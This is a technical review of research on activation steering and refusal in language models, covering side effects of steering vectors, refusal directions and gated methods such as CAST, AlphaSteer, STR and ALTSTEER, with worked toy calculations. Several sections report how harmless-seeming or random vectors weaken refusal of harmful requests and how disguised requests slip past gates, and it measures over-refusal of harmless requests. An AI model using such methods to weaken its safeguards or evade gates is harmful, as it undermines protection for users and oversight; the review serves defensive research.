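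### Faithfulness to a supplied document

Goyal and Daumé saw a similar pattern when they steered the same models to rely on a supplied document. For example, if the document says Duke won the 1994 US college basketball championship, a faithful model answers Duke even if it knows that Arkansas won. Steering raised the share of faithful answers by 8 to 27 points, depending on the model and method. Without a document, accuracy changed by at most 7 points.

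Accuracy fell when the document was about a related but different fact, such as Kentucky's win in 1996. On such questions, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 46% to between 21% and 25%, and Qwen2.5 7B from 25% to 8% or less.

The vectors seem to have made the models rely more on whatever text they were given, whether or not it answered the question. None of the examples used to make the vectors contained an irrelevant document, so they couldn't distinguish "use the document" from "use the document if it is relevant". The same could be true of over-refusal, since those examples contained no disguised harmful requests. Adding some might help, but Goyal and Daumé doubt that it would protect a model against new disguises.

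### Measuring side effects across 67 behaviours

Goyal and Daumé knew which neighbouring behaviours to check, but a developer steering towards, say, brevity may not know which behaviours will change. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviours, from empathy to making small code patches, and built a difference-of-averages vector for each. They then recorded how steering towards one behaviour changed all the others in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

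The results form a "cross-effect matrix". Each row is a steered behaviour, each column is a measured behaviour, and each entry is the effect of steering the first on the second. Some vectors failed to change even the behaviour they were meant to steer, which left 52, 52 and 47 usable rows for the three models.

To calculate one entry, Ong and colleagues steered towards behaviour A at five strengths, some of them negative, and generated four answers at each strength to each of 96 prompts. A separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer for behaviour B, usually from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the 20 scores. Its slope is

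slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where α is the steering strength, ᾱ is its average over the 20 answers, and s is the score. The entry in the matrix is the average slope over the 96 prompts. Here are invented scores for one prompt, averaged over the four answers at each strength:

| Steering strength | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

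The average strength is zero, so the top of the fraction is −0.04 − 0.02 + 0 + 0.022 + 0.044 = 0.006. The bottom is 0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0 + 0.0001 + 0.0004 = 0.001. The slope is 6 points per unit of steering strength, so behaviour B rises by 6 × 0.04 = 0.24 points over the full range of 0.04.

Ong and colleagues used the widest range of strengths that still produced normal text, so the range differs from vector to vector. They counted two behaviours as coupled only if the average slope differed clearly from zero after correcting for the thousands of pairs they tested.

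By that standard, 33% to 50% of pairs were coupled, depending on the model. A typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. Most changes were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, about the size of the change in the example. Only 7% of the couplings in the smaller Gemma model and just over a fifth in the other two exceeded half a point.

About 64% of the variation in the matrix followed a single pattern, in which steering made answers either fuller or terser. For example, steering towards clear explanations of policy also made Gemma 3 4B give more suggestions and explain more of the background to an idea. Length accounted for at most 19% of the variation, and the pattern persisted after Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, so it is probably not just an artefact of a judge that gives longer answers higher scores.

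Refusal and related safety behaviours mostly did not follow this pattern in the two Gemma models, but they followed it much more closely in Qwen2.5 7B. A vector meant only to make answers fuller could therefore affect refusal differently across model families.

The matrix has two limitations as evidence about early steering. Ong and colleagues steered every token of both the prompt and the answer, and steering only the start of the answer might disturb fewer behaviours. They also used ordinary and borderline prompts without attacks, so the matrix covers the control test but not the robustness test.

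### Why similar vectors need not have similar effects

Developers can look for side effects with little compute by comparing the steering vectors themselves. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If a vector for politeness is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, a developer might conclude that steering with it won't affect refusal.

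Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity between steering vectors is a poor guide to side effects. In its plain form, it explained between 1% and 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours left out of the fit. The best of several refined versions explained 23%, but they could identify the best version for each model only after seeing the results. Vectors more similar to the refusal direction did not increase refusal more. The correlation was slightly negative in all three models, though too weak to distinguish from zero.

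The side effects of steering aren't symmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer has more room for caveats, but an answer focused on caveats covers less of the topic. In 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behaviour affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs, as they did here.

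Cosine similarity cannot correctly predict both effects in such pairs, because the similarity of A to B is the same as that of B to A. Any sign a developer predicts from it will be wrong for one of the two effects.

However, asymmetry alone doesn't explain why similarity performs so badly. If 18% to 26% of these pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric measure must get the sign of one effect wrong in each of them, or 9% to 13% of all effects, but it could in principle get the rest right. The larger problem is probably that a vector's direction at one layer is weak evidence of how later layers will process it.

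### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues therefore developed a forecast that takes some of that later processing into account. It needs a steering vector for A but no steered text. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model and recorded the hidden states at the layer where steering would take place and at another layer four or five layers later. From these records they fitted two things:

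- a linear map W, which predicts the later hidden state from the earlier one;
- a probe r for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the later hidden state.

The forecast for the effect of steering A on B is (W v_A) · r_B. W maps A's steering vector, v_A, to the later layer, and the dot product with B's probe, r_B, gives the predicted effect on B there.

Because the forecast represents the steered behaviour by a vector and the measured one by a probe, it can give opposite signs in the two directions. In a toy model with two numbers per hidden state, suppose that W changes nothing and that the vectors and probes are:

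| | Steering vector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.2) |
| Uncertainty disclosure | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.9) |

Steering towards thoroughness raises uncertainty disclosure by 0.3 (1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.9), but steering towards uncertainty disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.38 (−0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.38). The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is −0.6 in either order, so a reader relying on it alone would wrongly expect each behaviour to suppress the other.

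Ong and colleagues tested the forecast on behaviours whose measured effects they had held back. For the 10% of side effects it predicted would be largest, the forecast got the direction right in 68% of cases for Gemma 3 4B, 78% for Gemma 3 12B and 71% for Qwen2.5 7B. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

The forecast's advantage over plain cosine similarity is much smaller than this suggests. Cosine similarity got the direction right for 66%, 75% and 67% of the side effects it predicted to be largest, and on matched cases the difference between the two methods could easily be chance. The forecast was clearly better at ranking a new vector's side effects from strong suppression to strong amplification. Its average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The forecast also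 works for behaviours that have a probe but no usable steering vector.

A developer could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but not to skip testing. The forecast flagged a tenth of the side effects, and these included only about a fifth of the ones that turned out to be largest. Knowing which behaviours tend to change under any steering vector was a better way to find large effects, but it requires having steered the model before. The forecast was also weaker for four core safety behaviours, with rank correlations of about 0.18 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5 7B.

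### Harmless aims and weaker refusal

Steering can weaken refusal even when the developer's purpose and data are harmless. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) made two such steering vectors for each of three chat models: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 7B. One was meant to stop the model refusing harmless requests, and the other to make it write in JSON, a structured format that programs can read.

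Both vectors had their intended effects. In Gemma 7B, for example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%. But both also made all three models comply with harmful requests more often, including requests that were stated plainly. Disguised requests also succeeded more often.

The result for the first vector is not very surprising. Xiong and colleagues made it by contrasting refusals with compliant replies, so it is close to a refusal direction with the sign reversed. The JSON vector is better evidence of a hidden side effect, because nothing in its training data concerned refusal. Its effect on responses to harmful requests was smaller but still substantial.

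Xiong and colleagues argue that much of the damage occurs at the start of the answer. They measured the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models' predictions along a fixed set of harmful answers and found that it was largest in the first few tokens. Steering made the usual openings of a refusal less likely, and the model then continued from whatever opening it had produced. With the JSON vector, the first token often began a JSON structure. A refusal usually begins as ordinary prose, so steering towards JSON also makes refusal less likely.

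This agrees with what Qi and colleagues found about safety training, but it doesn't establish that the opening causes the damage. On a fixed harmful answer, both models would predict the later words easily once given the first few, so the divergence between them would shrink whatever its cause. Xiong and colleagues also steered throughout the answer. Switching the vector off after the first few tokens would show how much of the damage comes from the opening.

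They found a second possible cause in the hidden states, which they plotted in two dimensions using t-SNE. When they drew a boundary between harmful and harmless requests, steering with either vector moved about 60% of the harmful ones across it. t-SNE distorts distances, so the percentage means little by itself, but it is consistent with Goyal and Daumé's account, in which refusal fails when the model represents a harmful request as harmless.

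Other vectors have similar effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examined six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards "self-awareness" raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%. This loss of safety may be avoidable, since *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* attributes it to a part of the vector that contributes little to the intended effect.

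### Random vectors as a baseline

A vector that weakens refusal could do so because of its particular direction or simply because it disturbs the model. Adding random vectors of the same length helps separate these explanations, but the evidence from doing so is mixed.

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) reported that steering in random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The later conference version gives a range of 1% to 13%, which is probably the better estimate. It also reports that steering with harmless features from a sparse autoencoder raised compliance by a comparable amount, which suggests that choosing a vector that appears harmless does little to prevent the effect.

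Ong and colleagues found almost no effect when they added a random vector at 7.5 times their normal strength. The judge's scores changed by about 0.007 points. This was a small control, with one random seed and six entries of the matrix.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an average score can hide rare failures. If a random vector made a model comply with 2% of the harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and each failure lowered its refusal score by the maximum of 3 points, the average over harmful requests would fall by 0.06. Only one of the six sets of prompts in the matrix contains borderline or harmful requests, so the average over all the prompts would fall by about 0.01. A rise from 0% to 13% in compliance with harmful requests would be serious for safety, but it would lower the overall average by only 0.065, less than the 0.10 or so that the full matrix could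 reliably detect.

In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, with any chosen direction. Adding a random vector as long as the hidden state would therefore typically move the state along the refusal direction by less than 2% of the state's length. Random vectors that weaken refusal probably do so by disrupting the model more generally, which should happen more often with longer vectors.

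Random vectors can do some damage, but disturbance alone does not easily explain the cases where a chosen vector raised compliance by tens of points. A direct comparison would test random and chosen vectors of the same length on the same model and requests.

### Many refusal directions, one trade-off

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* suggests that if one refusal direction causes too much over-refusal, looking for a better one won't help much. The paper derives 11 directions from different kinds of request that a model should decline or often does decline, including requests that are harmful, are too vague to answer, ask for things the model can't do, or treat it as a person.

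The directions were clearly distinct, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Sampling error doesn't explain the differences, because two directions estimated from separate samples of the same kind of request usually had a similarity above 0.95.

Yet the directions had nearly the same effect on whether a model refused. Steering Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B or Qwen 7B towards refusal along almost any of them made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. At the strengths the paper emphasises, most directions made the models refuse nearly everything, which would hide any differences between them. Results at lower strengths are more informative. The table shows four of the directions in Gemma 2 9B, with the percentage of harmful requests refused followed by the percentage of harmless ones:

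| Requests used to derive the direction | Vector of length 30 | Vector of length 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as a person | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 |
| Too incomplete to answer | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 |
| Help with crimes | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 |

Directions of the same length give quite different results. But the "person" direction at length 60 produces almost the same rates of over-refusal and harmful-request refusal as the "crimes" direction at length 30, so these two differ mainly in strength. Not all the directions match this closely. At length 30, the "advice" direction caused 16 points more over-refusal than the "crimes" direction, with no increase in refusals of harmful requests.

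The absolute levels are harder to interpret. The researchers built the test set so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. Over-refusal of 38% would mean that steering towards refusal made the model refuse fewer harmless requests. Something else probably changed between the runs, so the comparison between directions is more reliable than the percentages.

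The steering direction more clearly affected how the models refused. Gemma 2 9B cited its own limitations when steered along the "person" direction, said that it didn't understand when steered along the "incomplete" direction, and cited harm or illegality when steered along most of the safety directions. This pattern was less consistent in the other two models.

The directions' effects also differed more when they were removed than when they were added. Removing the direction derived from over-refusal ended 74% of Qwen 7B's refusals but only 4% of Gemma 2 9B's. Removing a direction derived from a mixture of all 11 kinds of request ended most refusals in all three models. The different kinds of refusal therefore seem to share a large component while also having parts of their own.

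A vector that acts mainly on the component shared by refusal directions changes the odds of refusal for both harmful and harmless requests, which helps to explain why neighbouring behaviour worsens. Using a different refusal direction therefore mostly changes the strength needed and the wording of the refusal.

### How many dimensions refusal needs

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions a developer has to steer at once to control refusal reliably. They defined a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number t for which each extra direction up to t makes the behaviour easier to induce by adding the directions and easier to suppress by removing them, while directions beyond t make little difference. They counted a result as a success only if the text also remained coherent.

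Tests on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct used one, two, three and five directions. One direction was enough in both models for refusals that come from safety training. Several methods of extracting that direction worked about equally well, which fits the finding that distinct directions can have nearly the same effect.

However, even five directions did not reliably control what Wang and colleagues call refusal in general contexts. These directions came from harmless questions that the model had either answered or refused on instruction. Removing them from Llama 3.1 8B left most such refusals in place, and removing them from Qwen2.5 3B damaged the text it generated. The direction for safety refusals also did little to prevent refusals caused by an instruction.

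Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a more complex geometry than safety refusal, but they also took the two sets of directions from different positions in the text. For safety refusal, they used hidden states from the end of the request, before the model had begun to answer. For general refusal, they used hidden states from the end of a finished response, well after the model had decided to refuse. Those later states may mainly reflect how refusals end. An instruction to refuse also stays in the prompt, where the model can attend to it at every step, so removing a direction has to counteract the instruction each time. Extracting both sets of directions at the end of the prompt would show whether general refusal needs more than five dimensions.

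## Methods that confine steering to the requests that need it

Steering towards refusal usually makes a model refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests, and choosing a different refusal direction mostly doesn't help. Researchers have therefore tried to make steering depend on the request. Some methods switch it on only for requests that look harmful, and others design the edit to be close to zero on harmless ones. A third group trains the steering vector, or the layer that receives it, to preserve chosen behaviours.

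### A gate with a condition vector

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced conditional activation steering (CAST), the gating method that later papers most often use for comparison. CAST uses a behaviour vector v, which pushes the model towards refusal, and a condition vector c, which represents the kind of request that should trigger the push.

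To make c, they collected 4,050 machine-written harmful requests in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each request, then took the direction along which the averages varied most. When a new request arrives, CAST measures how much of its hidden state h lies along c:

similarity = |h · c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

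The basic method is the same in the published version, but it also passes the part of h along c through a squashing function, which changes the values. If the similarity is on the harmful side of a threshold, CAST adds αv. Otherwise it adds nothing.

In the toy model with two numbers per hidden state, suppose that c is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful states (5, 3) and (7, 5) then have similarities to c of 0.93 and 0.95, and the harmless states (2, 1) and (4, −1) have similarities of 0.89 and 0.39. A threshold of 0.91 separates the two groups, but (2, 1) is only just below it. Its component along c is 2, compared with 5.4 for the nearest harmful state, but the similarity doesn't reflect most of that difference because it ignores length.

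CAST uses an automatic search to pick the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that counts as harmful. For Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model built on Llama 3, the search picked layer 7 and set CAST to steer requests with a similarity below 0.048. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which reran CAST from its official code, reports that the check happens only while the model processes the prompt. Once triggered, the steering stays on for the whole answer, according to *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025).

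On 450 new harmful requests and 500 new harmless ones, the percentages refused before and after adding CAST were:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

A developer can also combine conditions, for example to refuse a request if it contains hate speech or asks for legal advice. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside one subject. The reversal worked better for subjects that differ clearly from the rest.

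### Unfamiliar kinds of harmless request

The harmless test requests came from Alpaca, like those used to build the condition vector, so these results don't show how the gate performs on other kinds of text. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, found that three models solved 79 to 96 of 100 school maths problems without CAST, but none with it. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, found a similar drop, from 74.6% to 0.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 82.9% to 1.1% in Qwen2.5 7B. Both groups attribute the drop to the gate misclassifying maths problems as harmful, and Kwon and colleagues' plots of the gate's scores support this.

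The version of CAST that Zhang and colleagues built for comparison with REACT triggered on only 1.2% of ordinary instructions. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* reports that, in its tests on toxic text, CAST often didn't trigger when it should have, so it preserved ability but did little to reduce toxicity, especially in Gemma 2 2B.

Such swings probably occur because the search fits the threshold to two samples, and a third kind of text can fall on either side of it. Maths problems resemble one another, so most land on the same side. A gate with a low average rate of false triggers could therefore still ruin one kind of task.

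### What a small error rate means when harm is rare

REACT's gate triggered on 4.67% of ordinary harmless instructions. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and assume that the gate catches 97% of those:

| | Requests | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 970 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | about 46,700 |

About 98% of the steered requests would be harmless.

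The precision reported in a paper can mislead because it depends on the share of test requests that were harmful. Kwon and colleagues' gate averages the cosine similarity between the last prompt state and a refusal vector over all layers, and steers whenever the average is above zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, it caught 76.5% of harmful requests, and 95.9% of the requests it steered were harmful. But about 39% of the requests in that test were harmful, so the gate must have steered about 2% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, if only one request in a thousand were harmful, its precision would drop to about 3.5%.

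A false trigger doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal. REACT's edit mainly changes one word near the start of the reasoning, and the model can still consider the request and decide to answer it. In the REACT experiments, the gate triggered on 70 of 1,500 harmless runs, but refusals rose by only one. At that rate, there would be about 670 extra refusals in the million, though one refusal is a poor basis for an estimate. The ungated edit raised refusals by 5.33 percentage points, and at that rate the 46,700 false triggers would cause about 2,500 extra refusals. The true number could be higher, since harmless requests that trigger the gate probably look more dangerous than most.

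A false trigger does more harm when the edit is stronger or longer. When Sheng and colleagues added a refusal vector to every request, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 4% of XSTest's borderline harmless questions, down from 92.4%. An edit like that would cause a refusal nearly every time a borderline question triggered it by mistake.

### AlphaSteer's null-space constraint

AlphaSteer has no threshold. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix Δ to produce the vector it adds:

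h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones.

They begin by looking for directions that harmless requests barely use. Put the hidden states of many harmless requests side by side as the columns of a matrix H. For any direction u of length 1, the total squared amount of u in those states is

Σ (u · h)² = uᵀHHᵀu

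The eigenvectors of HHᵀ are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the sum of the requests' squared components in that direction. An eigenvalue of zero means that no request in the sample has any component in that direction, and the directions with zero eigenvalues span the null space. Real requests have at least a small component in every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, that keeps about 2,460 of the 4,096 directions.

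The next step is a matrix P that projects a state onto the chosen directions and discards the rest. For a harmless request from the sample, Ph is close to zero, so any matrix M gives MPh close to zero too. That leaves M free to handle the harmful requests. With their hidden states as the columns of H_m, and a matrix R whose columns are all copies of r, Sheng and colleagues minimise

‖MPH_m − R‖² + a‖MP‖²

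The second term penalizes large values in MP, with weight a. A direct formula gives the best M, and Δ is then MP.

Because every column of R is the same vector, the solution has a simpler form:

Δh = (w · h) r

Because w is a fixed list of numbers, AlphaSteer computes a score, w · h, for each request and adds the refusal vector in proportion to that score. This makes the method closer to a gate than its derivation suggests, though the gate can be partly open.

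For a small example, let the harmless sample be (4, 0) and (2, 0). HHᵀ has eigenvalues of 20 for the first direction and 0 for the second, so P keeps only the second number of each state. Let the harmful sample be (3, 2) and (5, 2), and let r be (−1, 3). Without the penalty, w is (0, 0.5), which scores both harmful states at 1. With λ = 1, the edits are:

| Request | Hidden state | Score | Vector added |
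|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, from the sample | (4, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Harmful, from the sample | (3, 2) | 1 | (−1, 3) |
| Harmless, unlike the sample | (3, 1) | 0.5 | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| Harmful, in disguise | (3, 0.4) | 0.2 | (−0.2, 0.6) |
| Unlike either sample | (3, −1) | −0.5 | (0.5, −1.5) |

The constraint protects only requests that resemble the sample. An unfamiliar harmless request can receive half the refusal vector, and a disguised harmful one may receive too little to have an effect. In the last row, the score is negative, so the edit pushes the model away from refusal, which an on-off gate would never do.

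On real models, Sheng and colleagues tested seven kinds of disguised attack that they had kept out of the fitting data, although the harmful sample did include 1,000 prompts from a separate jailbreak collection. The table gives percentages before and after steering:

| Model | Disguised attacks blocked | XSTest questions answered | School maths solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 → 91.9 | 92.4 → 91.2 | 81 → 84 |
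| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6 → 97.3 | 97.2 → 95.6 | 96 → 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7 → 98.2 | 82.0 → 79.2 | 79 → 79 |

This is a much better trade-off than most steering achieves. The losses were three, four and seven answers out of XSTest's 250 questions. CAST blocked 67% to 81% of the same attacks. AlphaSteer's clearest weakness was an attack that hides the request in a code. It blocked only 63% of those attempts in Llama 3.1 8B.

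The maths scores are weaker evidence about unfamiliar requests than they seem, because the harmless sample contained 900 maths problems. Those problems may also explain why AlphaSteer avoided CAST's failure. A developer would need to check languages, subjects and document lengths that the sample leaves out. Zhang and colleagues also adapted a version for a reasoning model, but it barely improved the model's safety.

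The projection resembles the one in SKOP, but Luo and colleagues use theirs to protect attention and apply the same repaired vector to every request.

### Replacing the layer that receives the edit

In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered the model on every request and retrained the part that receives the steering. They targeted corrigibility, here a preference for accepting correction or modification, and wanted to protect a neighbouring behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests.

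Supervised transcoder replacement (STR) replaces one layer's feed-forward network with a transcoder, a wider network in which only a few features are active at a time. Editing one feature should then disturb less of what the model uses for other purposes. STR can steer only 256 features.

Yu and colleagues train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector. The loss has three parts:

- With steering on, the model should show more of the target behaviour.
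- With steering on, its predictions on harmful requests should stay close to those of the original model.
- With steering off, its predictions should match the original on the target examples, harmful requests and general text.

They then discard the temporary vector, freeze the transcoder and fit an ordinary steering method to its features. The table shows SSV, which trains a vector for the target alone, on three safety benchmarks that played no part in training. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the corrigibility score:

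| Model | No steering | Steered original | Steered replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 11.4 / 77.1 | 42.5 / 79.7 | 14.4 / 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.2 / 76.7 | 20.4 / 74.1 | 15.4 / 84.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.9 / 73.2 | 35.0 / 82.0 | 12.9 / 84.1 |

The replacement removed most of the damage in the Gemma models and kept the target behaviour. It did little for OPIUM on Llama 3.1 8B. OPIUM is an existing method that already trains its vector to preserve safety, and its attack success rate on that model was 17.4%, almost the same as without steering, so there was hardly any damage to repair.

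However, the target gains in Gemma 3 4B are small. Of the 2.5 points gained with the replacement, 1.4 came from the replacement itself, before any steering. Yu and colleagues also used only one steering strength, so weaker steering of the original model might have given a similar gain with less harm.

STR protects only what its training data covers. The loss includes general text only with steering off, and nothing in it protects borderline harmless requests while steering is on. The main experiments don't measure over-refusal.

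### Separate directions for separate reasons to refuse

*From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (Alagharu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to label its answers. Before replying, the model writes a special token that marks either a normal answer or one of five kinds of refusal. The five kinds are for requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, ask for something the model can't do, treat it as a person, or raise safety concerns.

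Alagharu and colleagues built a steering vector for each kind of refusal from the difference between average hidden states, keeping only the largest entries. For each new request, a probe on the last prompt state determines whether to steer towards or away from refusal, and the most probable of the five refusal tokens determines which vector to use. The steering then acts at every generated token.

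Over-refusal fell from 17.1% to 3.4% across five sets of harmless requests, and refusals rose from 65.2% to 79.4% across nine sets of harmful ones. Few steering methods improve both. But the probe's mistakes do more harm than an ordinary gate's. If the probe misses a harmful request, this method pushes the model towards answering it, whereas an ordinary gate would leave the model unchanged.

Disguised harmful requests remained a weak point. Steering raised the model's refusal rate on them from 20.5% to 44.6%, closing less than half of the gap to the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, which refused 77.4% without steering.

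Alagharu and colleagues also learned a single vector that combines the five. It transferred only weakly to Llama 3 8B Instruct, where over-refusal fell from 29.4% to 27.9% and harmful refusals rose from 66.8% to 67.4%. The categories may depend on the special training, because vectors built the same way from the base model pointed in almost unrelated directions.

In one published example, Alagharu and colleagues forced the model to begin with the token for a normal answer, and it still refused. When they steered every later token, it answered. This was a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often changing only the first token fails.

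### From refusal to an alternative

ALTSTEER, the method that uses Kwon and colleagues' gate, is designed to improve refusals as well as increase their number. Once the gate triggers, ALTSTEER first steers the model towards refusal, then gradually towards a safe alternative. For example, if a user asks how to exploit a software flaw, the alternative could be advice on reporting it.

The alternative vector is the difference between average hidden states for refusals with an explanation and for bare refusals. Kwon and colleagues remove its overlap with the refusal vector, then vary the two strengths with the number i of tokens generated:

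refusal strength = 1.5 × (1 − √(i/512))

alternative strength = 1.0 × (1 + √(i/512))

These are the settings for Llama 3.1 8B, where 512 is the maximum length of an answer. They give:

| Tokens generated | Refusal strength | Alternative strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 128 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 512 | 0 | 2.00 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, ALTSTEER raised the share of answers to harmful requests that offered an alternative from 24.5% to 74.6%. Among those answers, the share that also contained harmful information rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Multiplying the two shares shows that answers with both rose from 2.1% to 13.4% of all answers. This is a serious drawback for a safety method, although the measure leaves out harmful answers with no alternative, so the change in total harm could be smaller. In Qwen2.5 7B, which already offered alternatives 89.8% of the time, ALTSTEER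 slightly reduced the share of alternatives that were safe.

The timing experiments only partly support refusing first. Kwon and colleagues turned the gate off and tested two sets of 100 harmful requests, counting the answers that both refused and offered an alternative. The gradual schedule produced such answers for 96% and 80% of requests. Reversing it, so that the alternative came first, still produced them for 79% and 72%, and every answer refused the request. Switching abruptly after the first sentence produced them for only 11% and 12%. The model had probably finished refusing by then and was about to stop, so the shift has to begin while it is still writing.

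Kwon and colleagues also tried a simple rewrite, in which they detected short refusals and asked the model to add a safe guideline. This matched or beat ALTSTEER on all four benchmarks of harmful requests, but it needed an average of 1.6 model calls per request, compared with one for ALTSTEER.

### Borderline requests, disguised requests and cost

The table compares the five methods on the requests most likely to expose their mistakes. The figures are percentages before and after steering. They are for Llama 3.1 8B, except in the fourth row, which uses the specially trained Llama 3 8B. CAST's figures come from Sheng and colleagues.

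| Method | XSTest questions answered | Disguised harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | 92.4 → 90.0 | 48.0 → 80.6 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.4 → 91.2 | 48.0 → 91.9 |
| STR | not reported | not reported |
| Category directions | 72.0 → 96.4 | 20.5 → 44.6 |
| ALTSTEER | 93.6 → 93.6 | not reported |

AlphaSteer has the best combined evidence because it worked well against disguised requests with little loss on borderline ones. The category directions reduced over-refusal most, but over-refusal was much worse to begin with. They were also tested on disguised requests from a different collection, so the last column can't be used to rank them against the first two methods.

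ALTSTEER's unchanged score on XSTest needs careful interpretation, because its gate is triggered by signs that the model is about to refuse. The gate should therefore activate mostly on requests that the model would refuse anyway, and miss disguised harmful requests that the model answers. Consistent with this, the refusal rate on BeaverTails, the largest source of harmful requests, barely changed (74.9% before and 73.8% after). In Goyal and Daumé's terms, ALTSTEER has evidence on general ability and control, but little on robustness.

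An attacker who can run the model could also search for ways to disguise requests so that a gate's score stays low. A gate fitted to known attacks is not guaranteed to detect these new disguises.

CAST needs the least computation to run, with one comparison per request and a vector addition when it triggers. ALTSTEER's gate reads every layer once, and it steers at one layer. AlphaSteer takes about 90 seconds to fit, compared with 20 minutes for training the model to refuse on the same data. The published version multiplies each state by a full matrix, which takes about 17 million multiplications per token at each steered layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Calculating (w · h) r directly would give the same result with about 8,000 multiplications.

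The other two methods need more preparation. The category directions require a model trained to write refusal tokens, and STR requires a new transcoder for each model. The transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B replaces only part of one layer but has 131,072 features and more than a billion weights.
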